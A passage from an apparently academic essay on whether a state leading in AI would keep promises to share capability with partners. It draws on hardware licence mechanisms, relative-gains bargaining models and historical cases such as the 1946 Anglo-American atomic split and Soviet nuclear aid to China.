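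Control over the chips' software matters just as much. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every member of a group of major states must sign any change to the rules, so the leader cannot rewrite them alone. But each version expires, perhaps after three months, and if the group cannot agree on a new one, a majority must vote to extend the old one. If the leader and its allies made up half of the group, they could block an extension and let the partner's software lapse. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that the chips could always permit certain approved uses, including running models that the group has confirmed to be safe. Without such a rule, the partner's use of a supposedly irrevocable model would depend on a renewal every three months or so.

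The arrangement secures only what the leader has already delivered. It would not oblige the leader to share its next model, and the old model would lose value as better ones appeared. The partner would also need electricity and replacement chips, which the leader might be able to withhold. Aarne and Petrie consider programming the leader's chips not to deploy a new model until others have received it. They think this would be technically difficult without a trusted third party, and expect that states would more likely have to enforce sharing by other means.

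One of those means is a mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power by refusing to renew an operating licence. In the two-period model, this would keep the penalty for reneging high even after the leader had pulled ahead. Because the veto would give the partner lasting power to punish the leader, the leader would have to agree to it while it still needed the partner's help. The leader could later make chips without the licence mechanism, but replacing its existing chips would take time and give others a chance to react.

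Aarne and Petrie also estimate when states would stay in an agreement of this general kind. They assume that a state values winning the race 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and that a state which defects first has a 75% chance of winning. A 10% risk that a renewed race would end in catastrophe could then be enough to keep both sides in. The required risk rises with the defector's chance of winning. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, it is about 11% when that chance is 75%, but 33% when the defector is certain to win. A state certain to win by defecting would therefore have to see a much higher risk of catastrophe before it chose to stay in the agreement.

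The hardware also has to be ready in time. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it may take several more years to develop. States would then have to agree on a design, manufacture the chips under supervision, and replace or register those already in use. A leader that became dominant before they had finished could decline to install the remaining hardware.

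## The fear that sharing will create a challenger

A leader that wants to keep its promise may still break it, because the partner could use the shared capability against the leader. A rich leader loses little by giving 100 units to a poor partner, but it will hesitate if the partner can turn them into weapons or better AI.

The partner cannot easily remove this fear because it has a commitment problem of its own. It can promise to use AI only in hospitals and schools, but once it is stronger it may change its mind, or its next government may.

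### Relative gains

Political scientists call what a state gains compared with another state its relative gain. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states sometimes turn down profitable deals because the other side would profit more, and today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He expressed this in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what the state gains from a deal, W is what its partner gains, and U is how much the state values the deal. k measures how much the state minds falling behind. It is small between close allies and large between rivals.

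Suppose the leader has 100 units of capability and the partner has 20. A sharing deal would add 10 to the leader's capability and 30 to the partner's. Under Grieco's formula, the deal is worth 10 − 20k to the leader, where k is the weight it gives to the gap in gains, so it accepts only if k is below 0.5. Both states would be more capable, but the leader's advantage would fall from 5:1 to 2.2:1. If the leader thinks it needs 3:1 to be safe, it will refuse.

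Dividing the gains differently could save the deal. The deal creates 40 units, and if each side took 20, the leader would have 120 and the partner 40, which is exactly 3:1. A leader that insisted on keeping its 5:1 advantage would take just over 33 and leave the partner just under 7. So as long as one side can compensate the other, the fear may only shrink the partner's share rather than prevent the deal.

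Haggling over how to divide the benefits can itself hinder cooperation. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon models cooperation as bargaining over terms and then enforcing them. If states expect to deal with each other for a long time, the agreement is easier to enforce, but each state has more reason to hold out for better terms.

### More partners, a common enemy and easy defence

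Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in 1991 that relative gains matter most when there are only two states. When there are more, any two that cooperate gain on all the others, and a state that refuses to cooperate falls behind.

The example changes if the leader has five partners with 20 units each and makes the same deal with all of them. It gains 10 from each deal and ends up with 150, while each partner has 50. The leader then has its 3:1 advantage over any single partner, so it can accept all five deals although it would have refused a deal with only one partner, but the partners might unite against it.

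A common enemy also changes the calculation. In the last two rows of the table, the leader has one partner and a rival with 80 units.

| Situation | Before sharing | After sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Leader against its only partner | 100 to 20 (5:1) | 110 to 50 (2.2:1) |
| Leader against any one of five partners | 100 to 20 (5:1) | 150 to 50 (3:1) |
| Leader against all five partners together | 100 to 100 (1:1) | 150 to 250 (0.6:1) |
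| Leader and partner against a rival | 120 to 80 (1.5:1) | 160 to 80 (2:1) |
| Leader against a rival joined by the partner | 100 to 100 (1:1) | 110 to 130 (0.85:1) |

Sharing makes the leader safer if the partner stays on its side, and less safe if the partner defects. Some American officials already think about AI this way. Dennis and colleagues note that members of the Trump administration have stressed the strategic value of spreading American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets.

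This reason for sharing disappears if the leader defeats the rival. The partner's 50 units no longer help contain a rival, and the partner may now be the strongest state left that could challenge the leader. A partner that joins a coalition against China, for example, should expect the United States to become more wary of it if the coalition succeeds.

Powell offered a different answer to Grieco, also in 1991. He argued that states care about their own gains, and that a gap between those gains matters only because the state that pulls ahead could use force. The fear of falling behind can prevent cooperation when war would do little enough damage to be a real option, but states can accept unequal gains when war would ruin both sides.

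The leader's fear also depends on how easy it is to defend against attack. A leader that needs a 3:1 advantage to be safe must believe that a partner with little more than a third of its capability could attack it successfully. If an attacker needed three times the defender's capability, a leader with 110 units would be safe until its partner had 330.

If a leader expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, it also expects attack to become very easy, so it has good reason to worry about a partner that is catching up.

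### Bargaining over things that confer power

Some benefits make the recipient stronger in its next negotiation. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) studies this problem using the example of territory, which can support an army as well as a population.

In his model, state 1 demands some of state 2's territory in each period. State 2 either gives it up or fights a war in which the winner takes everything. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period, so each concession weakens state 2 in the next period.

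Here c is again state 2's cost of fighting, and δ is the discount factor. If territory had no effect on military strength, state 1 would demand a share of the territory that exceeds its chance of winning by c(1 − δ), as in Fearon's earlier model, and would then demand no more. When each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, state 1 makes a new demand in every period but gains only c(1 − δ)² each time.

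With c at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, state 1 gains five percentage points over ten periods, half a point at a time, instead of all at once. Starting from an even split, it takes everything in about 100 periods, because state 2 never loses enough in any one period to make war worthwhile.

A leader deciding whether to share AI is in state 2's position if its partner can use each transfer to press for the next one. The leader then has reason to give less each time than it would if the transfers didn't affect power, even if it would be happy to see the partner prosper.

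Whether the demands ever stop depends on how sharply a state's chance of winning responds to its share of the territory. Let b measure this response. If b is 0.5, a state with 80% of the territory wins only 65% of wars, so defence is fairly easy. If b is 2, a state with just 60% wins 70% of them. In Fearon's model the division can settle only where state 1's share is:

1/2 + c(1 − δ)/(1 − b)

When b is 0.5, this is 60%, and the two states move towards it from almost any starting point. State 2 loses territory more slowly as it approaches this division, because each concession reduces its power by relatively little.

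With b at 2, the formula gives 45%, but this is a tipping point. If state 1 starts with more than 45%, it eventually takes everything, and if it starts with less, it has to make concessions itself until it holds only about 5%.

By this calculation, the leader in the example could safely share more than once. The first deal raises the partner's share of their combined capability from 17% to 31%. A second deal of the same size would raise it to 40%, and a third would raise it to 46%, past the tipping point. Until then, the partner has more reason to fear the leader than the reverse.

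AI that can speed up AI research is an extreme case of the problem, because a state that receives it can use it to build a better system, and then use that one to build the next. A province provides taxes and soldiers but does not normally produce more provinces, and the total amount of territory in Fearon's model is fixed.

The ratio on the day of the transfer may therefore be a poor guide to the leader's later safety. Suppose the leader has 110 units and the partner has 50. If both grow by 20% a year, the ratio stays at 2.2:1. But if the shared system raises the partner's growth to 50% a year, the partner catches up in about three and a half years.

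Self-improving AI could also protect the leader. If states with more AI capability also improve faster, the leader's advantage over its partner will widen even after a transfer. Sharing is most likely to create a challenger when the partner lacks only what the leader is about to share. A country that already has the chips and electricity for large-scale AI research could gain far more from a leading model than one that has neither.

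### When one concession changes everything

In Fearon's model, gradual concessions can keep the peace, but only if each one shifts the balance of power only slightly. If a small piece of territory would suddenly make a rival much stronger, the state that holds it may prefer to fight. Fearon's example is strategic ground such as the Golan Heights. Powell cites the fate of Czechoslovakia in the 1938 Munich crisis as a case of bargaining over something that affects future power. He shows that such bargaining can fail for the same reason that states fight preventive wars.

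The state that would receive the territory cannot credibly promise not to use its new advantage.

Indivisible goods cause a similar problem. Fearon finds that a state that cares enough about the future will fight rather than give a dissatisfied rival even the smallest available piece. An AI leader can offer a weaker model instead of its best one, but there may be nothing useful to offer between a model that cannot automate AI research and one that can. The leader might then share generously up to that threshold but refuse to go further.

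### Who has shared nuclear technology

Nuclear technology offers the closest historical evidence, because a state that shares it may create a power that it can no longer coerce. To find out why states share it anyway, Kroenig (2009) assembled data for *Exporting the Bomb* on "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapons design, significant amounts of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, or help in building plants that produce them. The data cover 1951 to 2000, according to Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008). Such transfers are rare, so he had to allow for the small number of cases in his statistical analysis.

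Kroenig found that a state is less likely to give a country nuclear assistance if it is powerful relative to that country, and more likely if the two share an enemy. States vulnerable to pressure from a superpower are also less likely to help. Economic motives mattered little. Good Authority adds that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to provide assistance, though states that never intended to provide it may have been more willing to sign.

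Kroenig measures relative power by whether the supplier could invade the recipient with ground troops. In a talk on his book, Kroenig (2010) explained that a state with that ability has more to lose because it can no longer easily invade the weaker country, or threaten to, once that country has the bomb. The stronger state may also be drawn into regional crises, it has to spend money and attention on containing the new nuclear power, and its allies need its protection less if they have bombs of their own. A state that could never have invaded loses much less, and may benefit if the bomb constrains a stronger rival.

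France helped Israel's nuclear program between 1959 and 1965, a few years after the Suez crisis had shown how little military reach France had left. Both countries regarded Nasser's Egypt as an enemy. China likewise helped Pakistan, which shared its rivalry with India. Kroenig suggests that China may since have become more cautious about nuclear exports because it is building forces that can operate abroad.

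The Soviet Union is an awkward case for Kroenig's theory, since it helped neighbouring China before reversing course in 1959. Kroenig argues that it helped reluctantly, to strengthen an alliance against the United States. This is plausible, but a theory that allows a common enemy to outweigh relative power is harder to disprove with so few cases.

Critics have also questioned what Kroenig counts as nuclear assistance. He leaves out American cooperation with Britain and France because it came after both had the bomb, and he excludes research reactors, power reactors and equipment with both civilian and military uses. These exclusions matter for AI because much of what a leader might share also has both uses. Matthew Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that even civilian nuclear assistance makes a country more likely to start a weapons programme and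 to acquire the bomb. Fuhrmann argues that such assistance gives the country scientific knowledge and a bureaucracy with an interest in nuclear technology.

American policy did not always fit the theory either. The United States could project power almost anywhere, yet it settled for brief, tightly controlled visits to Israel's reactor at Dimona, and in the 1980s it put Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan ahead of stopping Pakistan's nuclear programme. In later work, Kroenig considers a competing theory, that states oppose an enemy getting the bomb but worry less about a friend getting it. American tolerance of Israel and Pakistan fits that theory well. An AI leader's close allies can feel fairly safe only if friendship matters more than relative power.

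Kroenig's premise that nuclear weapons protect weaker states has more support. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a nuclear power can sometimes coerce a nuclear rival by threatening a limited conventional victory. But it has to win without provoking nuclear escalation, so such opportunities should be rare.

If AI capability protects its owners in the same way, the leader will be the state least willing to share it. A second-ranked state would have more reason to share, especially with countries that the leader might otherwise coerce. But Kroenig's evidence is about which states gave help, not whether suppliers kept promises to give it.

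### When a growing lead makes sharing safer

Kroenig's findings suggest that dominance makes a state less willing to share, but the arithmetic suggests the opposite. If the leader in the first example had 1,000 units instead of 100, the same deal would leave it with 1,010 and the partner with 50, an advantage of about 20:1. The leader would have no security reason to refuse.

Fearon's model partly supports this view. When concessions come in fixed pieces or bring sudden jumps in strength, moderate imbalances of power can lead to war, while extreme imbalances are peaceful. But a very weak state may get little from that peace. It may give up its independence without a fight because it would almost certainly lose, or the strong state may leave it a little territory that isn't worth fighting for.

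A growing lead makes sharing safer only if the transfer does not grow in proportion to it. Suppose the leader promises its partner 40% of its own capability, and the partner already has 20 units. After the transfer, the leader's advantage would be 1.7:1 if it had 100 units and 2.4:1 if it had 1,000. It would never reach 2.5:1, however large the leader became.

For the transfer to be safe, the partner must also be unable to use it to grow faster than the leader. At the growth rates used earlier, a partner with 50 units would take about 13 years to catch up with a leader that had 1,000. The larger lead would delay this by ten years compared with a lead of 110 to 50, but it would not make the transfer safe.

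A larger lead makes sharing safer only if no fixed amount of capability is enough to threaten any leader. A country with a few nuclear weapons can deter one with thousands. If a certain AI model allowed its owner to design a devastating biological weapon, the leader would have to fear a partner that held it, whether the leader's advantage was 5:1 or 500:1. The leader must also be strong enough to face all its partners together, since 20 equal partners could unite to match a leader with a 20:1 lead over each of them.

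The effect of a growing lead also depends on the leader's aims. A leader that only wants to be safe from attack has less to fear as its lead grows, but one that wants to be able to coerce others has more to lose, because it can coerce more countries and each of them could use shared capability to resist. This may reconcile the arithmetic with Kroenig's evidence, since the powerful states he studied were protecting their freedom to use force as well as their territory.

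Even when all these conditions hold, a larger lead helps the partner only if the leader wants to share. The table combines the fear of a challenger with the two-period model, in which a selfish leader gives up no more than the penalty for reneging. It assumes that the partner starts with 20 units, that the leader gains nothing from sharing and insists on a 3:1 advantage, and that the penalty falls as the lead grows. The penalties are invented, and all figures are in units of capability.

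| Leader's capability | Largest safe transfer | Penalty for reneging | Most a selfish leader would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 30 | 13 |
| 200 | 47 | 15 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 313 | 5 | 5 |

When the leader has 100 units, its fear of creating a challenger limits how much it will give. As its lead grows, the partner at first gains slightly, but then the partner's lack of leverage becomes the limit. A leader with 1,000 units could safely give away 313, but the partner can count on only 5 and would have to trust the leader's generosity for the rest.

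## The United States ends atomic cooperation with Britain

Britain's part in developing the atomic bomb is a well-documented case of a partner that helped a leader first and waited for its reward. Britain gave most of its help between 1941 and 1945. By the summer of 1946, the United States was refusing to tell Britain how to build and run plutonium plants, which was what Britain most wanted to know.

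### What Britain gave and what Roosevelt promised

Britain initially led the United States in atomic bomb research. In 1940 two émigré physicists at Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a moderate amount of enriched uranium would make a bomb, and in 1941 a committee of British scientists set out the steps for building one. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, calls Britain the first state to decide to acquire the weapon. When President Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, the British showed little enthusiasm, partly because they thought their science was better.

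A year later the positions had reversed. Wartime Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant for separating uranium. The Americans had started the Manhattan Project and were reluctant to let British scientists join it. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, worried that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". Knowledge gives the weaker partner little bargaining power, because the leader keeps what it has already learned and can discover much of the rest itself.

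In the *Quebec Agreement* of 19 August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the bomb and promised never to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members would supervise the project. Scientists working on the same part of the project would exchange information fully. The two countries would share information about large plants only under special arrangements, and only as far as this helped to finish the bomb as early as possible.

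Under the fourth clause, the US President would set the terms on which Britain shared in any postwar industrial or commercial benefits, because the United States was bearing most of the cost of production. Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the President considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". In the two-period model's terms, Britain let the leader choose the share, s, after the leader had won.

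Britain got a firmer promise a year later. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled an aide-memoire, a short record of their conversation, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park. Under it, full collaboration on the bomb project for military and commercial purposes was to continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt seems to have meant it. According to the State Department's *Editorial note* on the second Quebec conference, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, noted a few days later that the President strongly favoured complete interchange with the British after the war.

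But the aide-memoire was a private understanding between two politicians. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Churchill lost office that July.

### The dispute over "full and effective cooperation"

When the war ended, the Americans told the British that the supply of information must stop until the two governments had made new arrangements. Clement Attlee, the new Prime Minister, went to Washington in November 1945 to get it restored. In a short memorandum signed on 16 November, he, President Truman and the Canadian Prime Minister, Mackenzie King, said they wanted "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy" and asked the Combined Policy Committee to work out how. The day before, they had publicly proposed a United Nations commission to bring atomic energy under international control.

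The committee's work began well for Britain. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record that in December Robert Patterson, the American Secretary of War, said a new agreement would replace the old one completely, including the clause on commercial benefits. An American draft then provided that the countries would exchange whatever information each needed for its own programme.

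The American members drew back while the committee was considering this draft. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a summary by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, gives two reasons. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register new treaties, and a published atomic pact might have damaged the talks on international control. Britain had also announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans doubted that such plants belonged in a country so exposed to attack. The British suggested recording the terms in the committee's minutes instead of signing a new agreement. The Americans answered that they would have to report this too, and on 15 April 1946 the committee deadlocked.

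Attlee wrote to Truman the next day and argued that "full and effective" had to mean at least a full exchange of information and a fair division of materials. The Americans held the engineering knowledge only because the two countries had agreed to build the plants in America.

Truman replied on 20 April that the Quebec Agreement had never obliged the United States to help Britain build plants after the war. He called the memorandum's wording "very general" and said he would not have signed it if anyone had told him it created such a duty. The excerpts of this reply that Truman reprinted in *Control of Atomic Weapons* (1956), an instalment of his memoirs, do not mention Hyde Park.

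In a second message on 7 June, Attlee reminded Truman that Britain had helped the American project believing it would have free use of the results, and had turned its own efforts to radar and jet engines. He added that the two countries were still cooperating over raw materials, and asked why they should stop pooling information. Truman wrote that he did not answer immediately because he could not state a policy until Congress had acted.

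Attlee urged Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, to support his reading of the memorandum, but King declined. The Canadian embassy wrote only that Canada had given the Americans full information and had an American official permanently stationed at its Chalk River plant. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, saw this letter as a way to avoid interpreting the disputed memorandum at all. Canada, the other partner in the arrangement, therefore did not penalize the United States for disappointing Britain.

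Whether the United States broke its word depends on which document is used to judge it. Attlee had a weak case under the Quebec Agreement, which tied the exchange of plant information to finishing the bomb and left commercial benefits to the President. The November memorandum was ambiguous. An American official recalled in the State Department's *Meeting of the American Members of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) that the United States had been ready in November 1945 to exchange scientific information and decide everything else case by case, which partly supports Truman. The aide-memoire is much harder to reconcile with Truman's actions, because it covered military and commercial work and could be ended only by both governments together, yet the United States ended cooperation on its own.

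### What had changed since 1944

On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. It restricted the release of civilian as well as military information and allowed the death penalty for the most serious breaches. Americans could not exchange information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place.

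American officials later cited the Act as their reason for refusing to cooperate fully. In June 1947 Ernest Bevin, the British Foreign Secretary, told the American ambassador, Douglas, that people in London felt the United States had not observed the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. Douglas replied that the law prohibited a full exchange, according to his report, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*.

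The Act cannot explain the original refusal, however, because Truman turned Attlee down six weeks before the Senate passed the bill and more than three months before he signed it. But the Act made the refusal difficult to reverse by effectively binding the government not to share, when it had found no way to commit itself to sharing.

Two earlier changes explain more. The bomb had worked, so the United States knew it was valuable and no longer needed British scientists to finish it. Britain had also already made its contribution and could not take it back. In the two-period model, V had risen and P had fallen.

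Britain kept some leverage over uranium. The two countries bought ore jointly, mostly from the Belgian Congo, through the Combined Development Trust. In July 1946, while the dispute over information was unresolved, they agreed to divide new ore equally for the time being. As Attlee complained, the Americans went on cooperating in the field where they gained from it.

Britain might have used the ore to demand information that summer, but doing so would have been risky because Congress had not yet approved the loan to Britain that was to replace Lend-Lease.

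### Whether secrecy and accident explain it better

Most members of Congress knew nothing of the wartime agreements when they voted for the Act. They might have made an exception for Britain had they known what the United States owed it. Britain did not publish the Quebec Agreement until 1954, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

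When Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper learned that the United States needed British consent to use the bomb, they were disturbed and pressed the government to end that commitment. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* recorded in November 1947 that Vandenberg would feel bound to propose conditions on aid to Britain if negotiators did not achieve this and other aims. The senators might have been more generous in early 1946, when relations with the Soviet Union were better. But Congress's ignorance of the Quebec Agreement cannot explain Truman's refusal, because he knew about the agreement and relied on it.

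The misfiling of the American copy of the Hyde Park aide-memoire probably does not explain the end of cooperation, because the American government had the text nine months before the committee reached deadlock. Officials lacked an authenticated text after Roosevelt's death, and Henry Stimson, then Secretary of War, asked the British for a copy. Churchill enclosed a photograph of it with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* during the Potsdam conference in July 1945.

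The spy scandal in Canada probably affected the law. In February 1946 the public learned that a Soviet spy network had operated there, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the wartime laboratory in Montreal, later went to prison. Brown writes that the news helped those in Washington who opposed any exchange with foreigners. The bill's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information". But Truman, Attlee and King already knew about the network when they signed their memorandum in November 1945, so the discovery had not stopped them from promising cooperation.

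Congress was also preoccupied with whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. Truman had withdrawn his support from an earlier bill that the army had helped write. McMahon's bill put a civilian commission in charge and at first allowed some international exchange of scientific information. *The McMahon Bill*, a history of the episode, recounts that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, attacked the bill's security provisions as weak. Tighter secrecy may have made civilian control easier for its critics to accept.

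If so, Congress cut Britain off without thinking much about Britain. This account is plausible, and it describes a less deliberate breach than one in which a leading power weighs the consequences of breaking its promise and accepts them. British leverage could still have mattered, because if the army had needed British help in 1946 as it had in 1943, it would have had a strong reason to ask Congress for an exception.

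### Uranium brings the Americans back

The arrangement of July 1946 gave Britain half of the new ore before Britain had large reactors to use it. By late 1947 Britain had about 3,200 tons in stock, while the American bomb programme was running short of ore. In November the United States decided to reopen negotiations.

The American members of the Combined Policy Committee met to discuss what they could offer. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the new Atomic Energy Commission, warned that the Act imposed very strong restrictions. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, replied that he would defend any exchange that benefited the United States, because the Act's stated purpose was to promote national security. Congress had not amended the Act since June, when the ambassador told Bevin that it forbade a full exchange, but officials were now looking for exchanges it allowed.

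The State Department minutes also show the limits of Britain's leverage. One official observed that the department's proposed offer was the same one the US government had been prepared to make in November 1945, when it was under less pressure. The need for ore had returned the United States to its earlier position without producing a better offer.

In December, Lovett reported in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London* that the congressional atomic energy committee, including Vandenberg and Hickenlooper, was entirely sympathetic to the plan for the talks.

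On 7 January 1948, the three governments agreed to a temporary working arrangement, which they called a modus vivendi. They recorded it in the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee, much as the British had proposed in April 1946. The Americans had objected then that doing so would endanger the United Nations talks. By 1948 they expected little from those talks, so the objection mattered much less, and they now wanted a deal.

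They did well out of it:

- The United States would receive all of the Congo's production for two years, together with 250 tons already on its way to Britain.
- Britain would release most of its idle stock for American use.
- The Quebec Agreement lapsed, and with it Britain's right to be asked before the United States used the bomb.
- Britain was no longer subject to the clause that let the President decide its commercial benefits.
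- The countries would exchange information in nine agreed areas, as far as their own laws permitted.

In a draft of his report to Congress, Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett wrote that the terms on information seemed "heavily loaded in our favor" (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948). The British had arrived with orders not to ship any of their uranium stock. They gave way after the Americans argued that no part of the Western world would be secure if the American bomb programme suffered. Britain also needed Marshall Plan aid. The State Department did not want to make that aid depend on uranium, but Britain's need for it still made a long dispute with Washington dangerous.

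The ore was therefore enough to restart cooperation, but not to get Britain the engineering information Attlee had wanted. The 1948 bargain had the same weakness as the wartime one: Britain gave up a measurable amount of ore in return for later exchanges whose value depended on American discretion. Arneson acknowledged that the United States was more restrictive in practice than Britain would have liked, and blamed the 1946 Act.

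Britain asked for complete collaboration after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By then, as Brown notes, the United States already had what it wanted from the 1948 agreement. Any remaining chance of a joint programme ended in February 1950, when British authorities exposed Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet spy. He had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, during the war.

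### Britain builds its own bombs

Britain had begun planning for plutonium production by September 1945. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to make a bomb, and Bevin argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. American secrecy slowed the work but could not stop it. When Britain requested technical help in 1947, it said the unsolved problems could delay particular operations by six months or more without affecting the main course of the programme, according to a State Department record.

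Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, but this did little to restore cooperation, perhaps because the United States was still far ahead. It had a large stock of atomic bombs, and a month later it tested its first thermonuclear device, a forerunner of the hydrogen bomb. President Eisenhower thought the 1946 Act treated allies unreasonably, and Congress relaxed it in 1954, but Britain gained little in practice.

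In July 1954 Churchill, back in office, recommended that Britain build a hydrogen bomb too. As British bombers entered service in 1956, the American air force decided to share some of its targeting plans with the Royal Air Force. The Suez crisis interrupted the two countries' negotiations later that year, but the talks resumed in early 1957.

Full cooperation returned in 1958. Eisenhower signed an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act on 2 July, and the next day the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allowed them to exchange information on nuclear weapons. Under the amendment, the United States could share weapon designs only with an ally that had made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons. Britain was the only ally that qualified, and it had made that progress without the American help it had asked for in 1946.

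The Soviet threat seems to have decided when the United States agreed to renew cooperation. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and Americans suddenly felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower suggesting that their countries pool their efforts, and on 25 October the two leaders declared that they would. Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test came two weeks later, on 8 November, although Eisenhower already knew that Britain was close because it had been testing designs since May.

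The British programme probably mattered more for the terms. It gave Britain valuable designs and test results to trade. It also reduced what the United States could lose by sharing, because withholding information could no longer keep Britain from becoming a nuclear power. This case does not show how much each effect mattered, and only the first is leverage in the sense used here.

Even this success may have reduced Britain's independence. *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958* (Holmes, 2016) argues that the renewed relationship favoured the United States and ended Britain's pursuit of an independent deterrent.

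### How much this says about a hegemon

In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, but it was not a hegemon. The Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe, and the Americans wanted British support against it. A leader with a rival can gain by strengthening an ally, yet the United States still withheld what Britain needed. If the leverage argument is right, a leader without rivals should be even less willing to share.

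But the Soviet Union also gave the United States reasons to keep secrets. Information sent to Britain might reach Moscow, as some did, and a Soviet attack might destroy British plants. A hegemon would not have those worries, so the case cannot show whether the United States would have treated Britain better or worse in 1946 if the Soviet Union had not existed.

Britain needed about 12 years to regain full cooperation, even though it had uranium to trade, a weapons programme of its own, and an American ally that feared the Soviet Union. A country that had helped an AI leader gain a decisive strategic advantage might have none of these, and it could not count on having 12 years to catch up.

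The dispute was also more about capability than income. Attlee wanted to know how to build plants that could supply both power stations and bombs. Nobody was yet making a commercial profit from atomic energy, so Truman never had to decide what share of the profit would be "fair and just".

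## The Soviet Union withdraws the bomb it promised China

Eleven years after Truman turned Attlee down, the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb and its blueprints, then withheld both. Shen and Xia (2012) studied the episode in *Between Aid and Restriction*, using Chinese foreign ministry files, Russian documents and interviews with people who had worked on the Chinese programme. They concluded that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev shared nuclear technology while he needed Mao Zedong's support against his Soviet rivals, and shared less once his position was secure.

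### How a research reactor became a bomb

Stalin offered his allies the protection of Soviet nuclear weapons but would not tell them how to build their own. After he died in March 1953, Khrushchev competed with other Soviet leaders to succeed him and wanted Mao's backing. When Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954, Mao surprised him by asking for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev advised him to spend the money on China's economy and rely on Soviet protection, but offered a small research reactor as a compromise.

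In January 1955 the two countries agreed to look for uranium in China together, with China selling its surplus to the Soviet Union. In April the Soviet Union agreed to build the reactor and a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for experiments, and to train Chinese physicists. Officially this help was for peaceful purposes, but Mao had committed China to a weapons programme five days before the January agreement was signed. Ivan Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser in China, recalled that Chinese officials repeatedly said they wanted to learn how to make material for a bomb, and that the Soviet side did not respond.

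Moscow was slower to help with missiles, which were plainly military. When China asked for comprehensive aid in August 1956, the Soviet Union offered little more than teaching materials, instructors and university places for 50 students. In March 1957 it added two sample missiles based on the German V-2 of the Second World War. Shen and Xia attribute the better offer largely to China's help during the crises in Poland and Hungary the previous autumn.

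The Soviet Union made its largest promise after Khrushchev nearly lost power. In June 1957 he defeated a group of senior colleagues who had tried to remove him, and in early July he sent a close ally, Anastas Mikoyan, to ask Mao for his views. Mao supported Khrushchev. In June Arkhipov had told the Chinese that he needed instructions before answering their latest request for help with bombs and missiles. On 22 July he told them that Moscow was willing to help.

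The two governments signed the agreement on 15 October 1957. The Soviet Union promised:

- a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints
- equipment for enriching uranium, and the uranium compound needed to start the plant
- sample missiles, and help in producing more
- help in designing a nuclear test site and training people to use it

Khrushchev was rewarding support that Mao had already given, which a selfish leader in the two-period model would never do. But he probably expected to need Mao again soon. He dismissed his powerful defence minister that month, and in November the world's communist parties were due to meet in Moscow, where Mao's attitude would affect Khrushchev's standing.

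### What China received

Deliveries began quickly, and in December 1957 two trains brought R-2 missiles and their equipment to the Chinese border. The R-2 was an improved V-2 that the Soviet army had already retired, but it gave Chinese engineers something to copy, and by July 1958, 1,357 Chinese soldiers had learned to handle such weapons. The reactor and cyclotron were complete by June 1958. Four sets of anti-aircraft missiles arrived that November, and in October 1959 a Chinese unit shot down a Taiwanese reconnaissance plane over Beijing.

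The Soviet Union also sent many specialists, although estimates of their number differ. One study counts 233 who helped design and build China's nuclear industry between July 1955 and the end of 1959. A former Chinese vice-minister remembered more than 1,000 in his ministry.

Moscow limited what the people it sent to China could teach. Each scientist who lectured on the bomb could describe only his own part of a 1951 design, and Soviet leaders rejected a proposal to share a more advanced one. The head of the Soviet missile forces told a general leaving for China in 1959 to discuss only equipment that China already had. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's missile programme, thought the Soviet Union wanted to keep China well behind by having it copy outdated products. The leader in Stafford and Trager's model similarly keeps its lead by sharing only its older discoveries.

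### The quarrels of 1958

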